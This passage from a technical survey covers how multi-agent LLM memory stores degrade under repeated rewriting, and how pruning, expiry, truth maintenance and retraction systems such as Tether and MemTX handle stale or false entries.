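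Usually, nobody knows in advance what the next agent will ask. If the summarizer knew which supplier the question would be about, 4 bits would be enough, but a summary that can answer for any supplier needs all 400. Colaco and Lahjouji equate the extra bits needed when the question is unknown with the uncertainty about the question, which here is under 7 bits. That is far too low for separate facts like these, where the difference is 396 bits.

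They therefore stress reversibility, meaning that an agent can recover what a summary left out. They predict that errors grow faster than the number of summaries when each summary permanently replaces the last, and stay level when the originals remain available. The formula covers only a single compression, so it does not establish this prediction.

### After every task, in batches or between sessions

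Some research systems, including Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, update their lessons after every interaction. Others update them after a batch of runs, or offline between sessions. Developers may have to schedule these updates, because agents do not necessarily make them unprompted. In *Agentsensus*, Pan (2026) gave simulated characters six optional actions for linking, revising and deleting memories. In runs of 40 to 80 rounds, the characters never used any of these actions, although they saved and retrieved memories constantly.

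Anthropic offers a feature called dreaming, which consolidates memory offline for agents that run on its Managed Agents service. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its launch in May. According to the feature's documentation, *Dreams*, a dream reads one memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, then writes a separate store with duplicates merged and new insights added. This usually takes minutes to a few hours. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can discard the result. The feature is still a research preview.

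Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that dreaming can find patterns across agents, such as recurring mistakes that no single agent would notice. Developers can review the changes before they take effect or let them apply automatically. Completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which uses the service for legal work, but the announcement gives neither the starting rate nor the number of tasks.

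A dream also replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, so it has the same weakness as any newest-wins rule. Zou describes a feature from the company Letta that is similar to Anthropic's. In this feature, called sleep-time compute, an agent rewrites its stored context between sessions.

### A useful memory that gets worse

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models keep rewriting lessons. In the main tests, the lessons came from successful runs or correct solutions, so flawed source material could not explain errors in the lessons.

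In one test, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful runs of ALFWorld's household tasks into ten lessons. The small model GPT-5-nano then rewrote this memory 200 times, reading six runs each time. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 test tasks with the ten lessons, but 22 after the 200 rewrites, three more than without memory. Two smaller agents each improved to 35 after 20 rewrites, then fell to 15 and 16. Both had solved 15 without memory.

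Another test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to these same puzzles. When it read all the solutions in one pass, it still solved 18 puzzles. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds, or 53 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the share it failed, but the main text shows that this is roughly the share it solved.)

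Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, accuracy averaged 70 percent with one-pass memory and 56 percent with streamed updates, a smaller but still clear gap.

The researchers also tried 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. Although the average changed little in the first round, the model then failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten attempts, which means that it solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. The early memory made it more reliable on the puzzles that fitted the lessons and unable to solve the rest. After ten rounds, it solved 20 puzzles at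 least once, and it solved those about 64 percent of the time.

Newer models showed a similar rise and fall when a coding agent managed its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete any entry. The table gives the percentage of 50 test puzzles solved.

| Model | Without memory | Best result | Step of best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
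| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Two models ended below their scores without memory, GLM ended level with its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed above its own. Each model's best result is the highest of several measurements, so luck accounts for part of each later fall. Luck matters most for GPT-5.5, whose best result was only one puzzle above its score without memory. It is a less likely explanation for the two 22-point falls. Prompt length does not explain the decline either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered scores by less than 4 points.

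### Three ways to write a bad lesson

A model can group experiences that do not belong together. In one type of puzzle, the solver had to keep only the objects inside a frame. GPT-5.4's lesson for it also included finding an object outside the frame with the same shape as one inside, and marking the center of the one inside. These steps came from two other types, and no puzzle in the set combined them. Models could tell the types apart when they had time. An agent free to keep raw examples stored all six types separately, but only after 568 examples.

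A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. After 20 rewrites, the ALFWorld memory recommended a desk lamp for tasks that involve examining an object under a light. After 200, several entries read "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". Of the 38 entries, 22 mentioned the lamp and two were identical. The memory had also lost the useful tip that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

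Lessons drawn from a narrow range of tasks can fit those tasks too closely. In one experiment, a model repeatedly given one type of puzzle kept solving the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a catalogue team that worked with only one supplier might record "60 requests a minute" as a rule for all suppliers.

In extreme cases, one lesson replaces all the others. After ten rounds on the 19 puzzles of six types, the memory held only one entry, about hollowing out objects inside a frame. A new puzzle required only erasing the objects of one color, but GPT-5.4 followed the entry and produced an empty grid. Without memory, it got all ten test grids right. The 2025 paper on ACE uses the term *context collapse* for this kind of loss, in which a rewrite shrinks a detailed memory to a short, much less informative one.

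Showing the model its failures did not prevent such errors. In one run, GPT-5.4 was given its failed attempts and their wrong outputs, which the researchers expected would help it remove bad lessons. But two of its five final lessons described a type of puzzle that did not exist, based on a line that recurred in its failed code.

### How early mistakes steer later rewrites

A model that updates a memory reads the existing entries along with the new experience, and may interpret the experience to match them. Suppose an early summary in the catalogue store states that the supplier allows 600 requests a minute but that requests often need retries. A later log with 540 refusals then looks like another reason to retry rather than evidence that the stated limit is wrong. The model stores a more confident version of the lesson, and the next update starts from that version.

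Details also disappear through repeated rewriting. A store that takes in 400 examples is rewritten 13 times if it takes them in batches of 32, and 400 times if it takes them one at a time. If each rewrite has a 98 percent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 77 percent chance of surviving 13 rewrites but only a 0.03 percent chance of surviving 400. Zhang and colleagues measured a milder effect of batch size. When the model had to consolidate every batch, average accuracy was 43 percent with batches of one, 48 percent with batches of eight and 59 percent with batches of 32.

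They then restricted what the model could see or do at each update, using batches of one. Without memory, accuracy was 38.6 percent.

| What happened at each update | Accuracy after 400 examples |
|---|---|
| Model saw the earlier lessons and could rewrite them | 43.2 |
| Model saw them but could only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Model saw them and could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0 |
| Model could only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
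| No lessons, only the raw solutions | 76.6 |

Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that they had been influencing the new ones. Hiding them did not help with batches of eight, perhaps because a model also uses existing lessons to judge where new material belongs. The model also wrote almost five times as many entries when it could not see the old ones, and the entries eventually overflowed its context window.

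These figures do not support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging step. Forbidding it recovered only 6.8 points of the 33.4-point gap between the first and last rows, and 6.8 points is no more than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

### Ten nights of rewriting

Zou's experiment had a better outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and edited its memory each night from that day's transcript. The memory limit rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth. At the end, the agent answered 76 percent of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14 percent for a version that kept only the latest messages that fit. On questions that needed facts from several sessions, the two versions scored 71 percent and zero. This shows that rewriting memory works better than dropping old messages,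 but not that it works better than searching a complete log.

Recall was no worse for older conversations than for recent ones, perhaps because the experiment differed from Zhang and colleagues' in several ways. It involved ten rewrites instead of hundreds, tested mostly facts instead of general lessons, and had a size limit that never forced the system to delete a whole item.

But rewriting did not repair plausible errors. In other runs, Zou altered 40 percent of the messages before each rewrite. When the alterations were passages or words from *Moby-Dick*, recall stayed at 76 percent, and in the one run that Zou inspected, none of the novel's text reached the memory. When the alterations were mostly plausible wrong details, recall fell to 60 percent. For 67 questions, the alterations removed the correct answer from some messages but left it in at least one. The agent answered 40 percent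 of these questions correctly, compared with 75 percent without alterations. A's figure of 600 is also a plausible wrong detail, and a nightly rewrite might keep it even if another transcript contained the measurement of 60.

### Training a model to consolidate

In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite the memory. For each new piece of text, the model proposed several updates to the same memory. Another model scored each update on whether it kept the important new information (coverage), left valid old entries intact (preservation) and added only supported content (faithfulness). Training favored the highest-scoring update over the lowest and rewarded memories that later led to correct answers. Without the scores for individual updates, the average result on the validation tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7.

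The trained model left out important information in 8.08 percent of updates, distorted information in 0.14 percent and invented it in 0.01 percent. The paper's reported improvements imply rates of about 13.5, 0.67 and 0.02 percent for the best earlier system on each kind of error. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, counted the errors and may have missed some. On a separate benchmark, HaluMem, the trained model made 46.8 percent of the required updates correctly and missed 48.6 percent.

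Even rare distortions add up. If each update has a 0.14 percent chance of being distorted and errors are independent, a store has a 43 percent chance of at least one distorted update in 400.

The faithfulness check can also help entrench errors, because it accepts new content supported by either the new text or the existing memory. If the memory already contains A's false limit of 600, a new entry that builds on it counts as faithful. Yang and colleagues tested single agents, so they did not measure how such errors spread through a team.

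### Merging several agents' accounts

In a team, several agents may record the same event. Pan's system, Agentsensus, simulates story worlds, such as the world of *Hamlet*, in which characters share one memory store. When a character saves a memory, a model compares it with up to five similar entries. If one describes the same event, the system keeps the shorter text and lists both characters as owners. In one world, the store was 3.1 times as large without merging, and the quality of the simulation was not clearly different.

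Merging also keeps copies from filling search results, but the number of owners doesn't reliably show how many of them observed an event independently. In a simulation of the war in Ukraine, ten characters and institutions owned the memory of one air-defense order. They may all have received the order, but they are not ten independent sources for the facts behind it. Characters who talked to each other also shared about ten times as many memories as those who did not, so some owners probably learned of events from other owners.

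If the catalogue team merged A's note, B's plan and C's confirmation, the merged entry would list a limit of 600 and three owners. Merging two agents' separate measurements would produce an entry with a limit of 60 and only two owners. An agent that chose the entry with more owners would therefore choose the false limit of 600. To prevent this, the store would need a method label for each owner, not just one for the entry.

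Keeping the shorter text also removes evidence. Pan examined 147 merges for which the discarded text survived in a log. In 44, the shorter version had lost a character's name, and in 18 of those the missing name belonged to whoever gave an order. For example, "Emperor Xian ordered Xiahou Yuan to ride out" became a statement that Xiahou Yuan rode out. Five of the merges combined different events, and the system cannot undo them.

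### Keeping the records and testing the rewrite

Keeping the original records is the remedy with the most evidence. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 52 percent of tasks without memory and 91 percent with a log of earlier runs. With lessons instead of a log, it solved 75 percent using ACE, 69 percent using Agent Workflow Memory and 57 percent using Dynamic Cheatsheet. The log held a summary of each run, so summarizing runs individually did little harm compared with merging lessons across runs. Logs did worse than ACE on AppWorld, a set of everyday app tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74 percent with ACE and at most 70 percent with logs.

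These tests also favor logs because all the entries fit in the context window. A team that works for months has to search its logs, and the search can miss relevant entries. Logs also preserve bad examples, and a later agent can use them to derive a deleted rule again. A team therefore still needs summaries, but it can use them as a guide to the logs rather than a replacement. Agents that read the summaries can also treat them more cautiously. Presenting the lessons as tentative hints in the prompt raised accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 48 to 66 percent.

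Another remedy is to adopt a rewritten memory only if agents do better with it on a set of past tasks. A dream saves its output in a separate store, so the two versions can be compared, though none of these studies tried such a rule. Letting the model decide when to consolidate is no substitute, because in Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs it raised accuracy with batches of one but lowered it with batches of eight and 32. Testing can also help find a harmful entry. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, agents succeeded more often after the deletion of a single lesson that had led them to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying. But the test tasks have to resemble the real ones, because the rule about ten workers and retries would pass a test that used only small catalogues.

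Grouping memories by task reduces false generalizations. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, an agent that built one memory from all its tasks ended 203 points behind an agent that drew lessons only from the current task. A model labeled about five times as many entries overgeneralized in the combined memory, and about 20 times as many useless. But separate memories lose some of the transfer between tasks that consolidation is meant to provide.

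Reversible rewrites limit the damage when the other precautions fail. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session produced each memory, and lets developers return to an earlier version. In the catalogue store, returning to the version before the summary would restore the link to the old page. If the team had to restore the whole store, they would also lose every correct entry added since. To repair only the line about the rate limit, they need a link from that line to the notes it was based on.

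## Pruning, expiry and retraction

A team can remove a faulty entry in three ways without restoring an earlier version of the whole store. *Pruning* deletes entries by a general rule, without checking whether they are true. *Expiry* takes an entry out of use after a set time or event. *Retraction* withdraws a particular claim, and whatever depended on it, because someone has found the claim wrong.

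| Operation | Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | A rule about age, use or results | Clutter, and lessons that lead to visible failures | A false entry that agents use often |
| Expiry | A date, or an event such as a new version | Facts that go out of date unnoticed | A claim that was false from the start, until its time runs out |
| Retraction | Evidence against one claim | A known error and its recorded consequences | Errors nobody has found, and consequences nobody has linked to them |

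### Pruning by age, use and results

An age rule deletes an entry once it is more than T days old. A use rule deletes an entry if agents have retrieved it fewer than u times in the last w days. An outcome rule deletes an entry if its average result is poor, but only after agents have used the entry in n tasks. Xiong and colleagues' outcome rule helped all three of their agents when the evaluator was reliable and harmed two of them when it was not.

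Entries can also fade gradually. Zhang (2026), in *Zengram-Lite*, describes a memory system for agents that run in a web browser. Each fact has an importance and a confidence, both between 0 and 1. Importance halves over a chosen period of h days:

I(t) = I(0) × 2^(−t/h).

Confidence in a fact rises when an agent confirms it and falls when an agent contradicts it. Zhang measured the size of the software and whether its functions work, but not whether fading removes more false facts than true ones.

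Suppose A wrote its note about 600 requests on day 0, another agent measured 60 on day 5, and it is now day 100. Agents have used A's note for 12 jobs in the last 30 days, most recently on day 98. Ten of those jobs succeeded because the catalogues were small. Agents have retrieved the measurement only once, on day 6. The rules would treat the two entries as follows.

| Rule | A's note (600) | Measurement (60) |
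|---|---|---|
| Delete after 90 days | Deleted | Deleted |
| Delete if retrieved fewer than twice in 30 days | Kept | Deleted |
| Delete after five uses if fewer than half succeeded | Kept | Kept |
| Importance starts at 0.8 and halves every 30 days; delete below 0.1 | Deleted (0.08) | Deleted (0.09) |
| The same, but each retrieval resets importance to 0.8 | Kept (0.76) | Deleted (0.09) |

Two of the rules keep the false limit and delete the true one, because they protect entries that agents use, and every agent that plans around 600 uses A's note again. In Zengram-Lite, C's "confirmed: 600" could also raise the note's confidence, because the system lets an agent confirm a fact just by seeing it again.

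### Choosing an expiry date

Expiry needs no evidence that a fact has changed, so it suits facts that change without notice. Choosing the period is difficult. If the supplier changes its limit at random, about once a year on average, an entry with a 30-day life has an 8 percent chance of going stale before it expires, and one with a 90-day life has a 22 percent chance. The shorter period leaves less time for errors, but 92 percent of the entries it removes are still true. Marking an expired entry "check before use" loses less than deleting it, since an agent that needs the limit can check the entry by sending the server a test request.

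### Old prohibitions that agents do not recheck

When entries have no expiry date, agents have to decide which old ones to recheck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested this with agents that inherited six one-line memories about a business. Each memory linked to its source record, but an agent could open only two records before choosing among five actions. According to one memory, a certain discount had hurt customer retention and nobody should use it again. In half the episodes, a later record had withdrawn this ban, and an agent that opened the memory's source would also see the later record.

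In the main run, six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families opened that source in 20 percent of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text, they opened it in 67 percent. Agents apparently see little reason to check a memory that reads as a settled rule.

The agents obeyed the withdrawn ban in 116 of 150 episodes. They followed the newer record in all 32 episodes where they had opened the source, but in only two of the other 118. When Nakayashiki made sure that one of the two records was the right one, decisions that followed the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten more models showed the same pattern.

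Showing agents the date of the latest source record for each memory had no clear effect. Telling them in one sentence to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on a possible action worked much better, raising correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The test favored this instruction, because only three of the memories stated constraints and the outdated one ruled out the most tempting action. Agents also needed less help when they could open four records instead of two, choosing the critical one 89 percent of the time. The study does not show how often constraints become outdated in real memory stores.

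An outdated constraint can stay in memory because obeying it produces no errors. If the supplier raised its rate limit from 60 to 600, a team that still kept to 60 would spend nearly three days on a job that needs less than seven hours. The server would accept every request, so the logs would contain no evidence that the entry was out of date.

### What remains after a deletion

Suppose the catalogue team learns that the limit is 60 and deletes A's note, which came from the old page. A *derivation graph* links each entry to the entries it was derived from. Here, B's plan and C's confirmation each link to A's note, and the summary links to all three. Deleting the note leaves the plan, the confirmation and the summary, which all still give the limit as 600. As Ding and colleagues point out, nothing in a typical language-model agent stops the content of a deleted record from surviving in material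 derived from it.

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model build a knowledge graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. Before any cleanup, 32.2 percent of test searches returned something that depended on the retracted papers. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers still left the figure at 28.0 percent, because most of the damage was in inferred links and summaries.

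Deleting everything downstream would go too far, since some conclusions also had support from sound papers. Choudhary therefore had the model list alternative sets of source statements for each item it created, where each set is enough to support the item:

L = {S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ}.

If D is the set of withdrawn statements, the item survives when at least one Sᵢ shares no statements with D. C's confirmation has only one set, which contains the old page, so it does not survive when the page is withdrawn. An entry stating that the server limits requests might have two sets, one containing the page and the other a test of the server, so it would survive.

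To check the lists, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach each conclusion. The lists for summaries agreed with this test only about a third of the time. Nearly all the mistakes were summaries kept when they should have been removed, because evidence for one sentence was counted as evidence for the whole summary. Separate lists for each sentence agreed with the test 100 percent of the time after the retractions and 88 percent after another kind of deletion. But the retractions affected only seven summaries, and a model may repeat a conclusion from its training even if the remaining sources don't support it.

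Rebuilding the graph from the sound papers didn't isolate the effect of the retractions. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while only 6,248 changed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers.

### Truth maintenance and circular support

Long before language models, computer scientists worked out how to withdraw beliefs whose support has failed. A *truth maintenance system*, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores each belief with its justifications, each a set of premises that together support the belief. When a justification fails, the system relabels the beliefs that depend on it (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *PACMI*). In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on, so the system can keep several incompatible views at once.

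Suppose the store holds a plan to send 60 requests a minute, and a measurement and the supplier's current page each support it independently. If the team withdraws the page, the system keeps the plan because the measurement still supports it. If the measurement then turns out to come from a different API, the system withdraws the plan because nothing else supports it.

This rule fails if entries support each other. Suppose B updates its plan and cites the summary, which already cites the plan. After A's note is gone, the plan and the summary still cite each other, so neither has lost its last justification. To avoid this, a system can first mark every derived entry as unsupported, then restore only those it can reach from observations that are still valid. The plan and the summary stay unsupported because their only remaining support is each other. Choudhary's lists avoid the loop because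 they contain only statements from source documents.

Once a system has the links, following them takes little computation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a method for conversations that does this in time proportional to the number of claims and links, without calling a model.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when an agent reads it

A conclusion can also fail because something it depends on has changed, even if every entry was true when an agent wrote it. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a software library that passed a security check because the key used to sign one of its components was valid. A later notice reports that the key was revoked. The notice does not mention the library, so an agent that looks up the library finds only the old result.

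The Tether system links each check result to the exact versions it depends on. When an agent retrieves a result, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and can rerun the check.

In simulated work histories, agents with an ordinary memory published 62 percent of the items that had failed because of a problem earlier in the chain. Agents with Tether published 0.3 percent of them and ran 37 percent fewer checks than agents that checked everything. A cruder form of expiry, which discarded all earlier results whenever anything failed, was equally safe for these items but needed 32 percent more checks than Tether.

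### MemTX and the cascade of withdrawals

Tether changes what agents see but not the stored results. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the store itself. It separates writing an entry from accepting it. A record normally moves through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. Three more states hold records that failed a check (quarantined), that a newer value replaced (superseded), or that the system permanently withdrew (revoked).

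Before committing a record, MemTX checks the writer's confidence or the source's authority, the record's validity dates, conflicts with other records, and whether anything the record depends on faces withdrawal. A's note could pass all four checks, since A's confidence of 0.7 exceeds the 0.6 threshold and the store holds no other limit.

Each record also lists the records it came from. When an agent revokes a record, MemTX follows these links and handles each record derived from it according to its type. In the catalogue example, if the team had stored A's note, B's plan and C's confirmation as beliefs, MemTX would revoke all three. It would quarantine the summary until someone rebuilt it from sound sources. If B's job had already started, the log would list the job's requests as effects that nobody can undo.

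The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 cases (60 with traps and 30 without) and on 56 harder ones. The table shows the percentage each method handled correctly.

| Model | MemTX, main cases | Best other method | MemTX, harder cases | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
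| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

The strongest competitor on the main cases was an earlier system to which the researchers had added cascading withdrawal, so the gap between them reflects MemTX's other features. Removing the cascade from MemTX lowered its score by about eleven points. Treating all descendants alike, instead of by type, barely changed the scores. In a separate test with 24 refund decisions, MemTX never caused an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the other methods did so in 12.5 to 50 percent of episodes.

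These results show that MemTX can handle the failures it was designed for. They are weaker evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the test cases around those failures and built their own versions of most of the competing systems.

### MemTxn and restoring an earlier state

*MemTxn* describes a different system, despite its similar name. Before accepting a value, the system checks that the cited passage contains all the value's words in the same order. In one test it accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones. The alterations added a negation, changed the word order or substituted words, which are the changes this check should catch.

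The check would reject A's note because "600" does not appear on the old page, which gives the limit as ten requests a second. But it would also reject a correct conversion, and it would accept 600 from an outdated page that gave the limit per minute.

MemTxn can repair memory without links between entries. Before an update, it saves a map of which version of each entry is active, and if something goes wrong, it restores the whole map. In the hardest setting tested, this succeeded in all 272 runs. Restoring only the entry that the update was meant to change failed in all 136 runs where the fault had also affected other entries. The tests used storage faults, such as half-finished updates, which an outside program had to report. They did not cover false beliefs discovered weeks later.

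Following links can miss some false entries, but restoring an earlier map also takes sound ones out of use. Suppose the team wrote 400 entries in the two weeks after A's note. Four of them repeat the false limit, and one of those has no recorded link. Following links, as MemTX does, removes A's note and three of the repeats but leaves the fourth. Restoring the map from before A's note removes all five from use, along with 396 sound entries. MemTxn keeps the displaced versions on record, so the team could review them and bring some back, but the researchers did not measure how much work that takes.

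MemTX can also withdraw sound beliefs, because it revokes every belief derived from the retracted record, even one that has another good source. A truth maintenance system would keep such a belief.

### What a retraction cannot reach

Retraction works only as well as the record of dependencies. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Tether, the model recorded nearly every link when the user stated a dependency in the same session as the check. When the dependency came up in a later session, the model recorded only 66 percent of the links, and agents published 22.1 percent of the downstream failures. Agents published one of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

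In one group of MemTX's harder cases, agents copied private content into a shared summary without naming its source. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. A store could log everything an agent reads instead of relying on the agent to name its sources, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that such logs only approximate what a result depends on. An agent may read ten entries and use one, so a retraction that follows the log could withdraw many results that didn't depend on the retracted entry.

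Withdrawing an entry from the store also doesn't remove the copies that agents have already loaded. If D retrieved A's note an hour before the team withdrew it, D still has the limit of 600 in its context window. The store could notify D, or require it to look up the limit again before starting a job.

Some actions cannot be undone. A team can cancel the rest of B's job but cannot take back the requests B has already sent or undo a block on its account. Even when actions are reversible, MemTX only records that someone should undo them and does not reverse their external effects itself.

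A cautious system can also withdraw true entries. Tether withdrew 9.6 percent of the check results that were still valid, because something they depended on had a newer version. Tether deletes nothing, so each of these withdrawals required only another check. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for multi-agent memory, warns against treating a shared topic as a conflict. For example, a later conversation about train travel does not invalidate an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate advice tied to the old one. The system therefore lists anything that might conflict, then checks each possible conflict against the original observations before withdrawing anything.

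### Who may retract an entry

Like any other claim, a retraction can be wrong or malicious. In MemTX, each record lists an owner and the roles that may change it, and agents can revoke committed records with a command. When a new value conflicts with a stored one, MemTX rejects the new value if the stored one arrived after the writer last read the store. Otherwise, it keeps the value from the source with more authority. If the values come from different sources with equal authority, MemTX quarantines the new one for the user to review.

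Both rules have weaknesses. An agent whose late write fails can try again, and the new write won't count as late because the agent has now seen the newer value. The authority rule could protect A's note, which cites official documentation.

A safer arrangement would let any agent challenge an entry but leave the final decision to the entry's owner, a designated reviewer or a decisive test. The challenge could be a separate entry that names its author, the disputed claim and the evidence, such as "the server refused the 61st request within a minute". *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) similarly recommends keeping unresolved checks on record so that later revisions must address them. It also warns that strict rules can hold back useful updates whose evidence nobody has confirmed yet.

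Meanwhile, A's note and the three entries derived from it could carry a label like PACMI's "needs verification", which keeps an entry available but lowers its rank in searches. PACMI never deletes the original text. Wang and colleagues compared it with a system that rewrote old memories in place, and found that PACMI answered 100 percent of questions about the past correctly, compared with 42 percent for the other system.

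Keeping the text also makes a mistaken retraction reversible. If the refused request came from a free account and the team's paid account does allow 600 requests a minute, the team can lift the challenge and restore all four entries. In MemTX, revocation is final, so an agent would have to write the revoked entries again.
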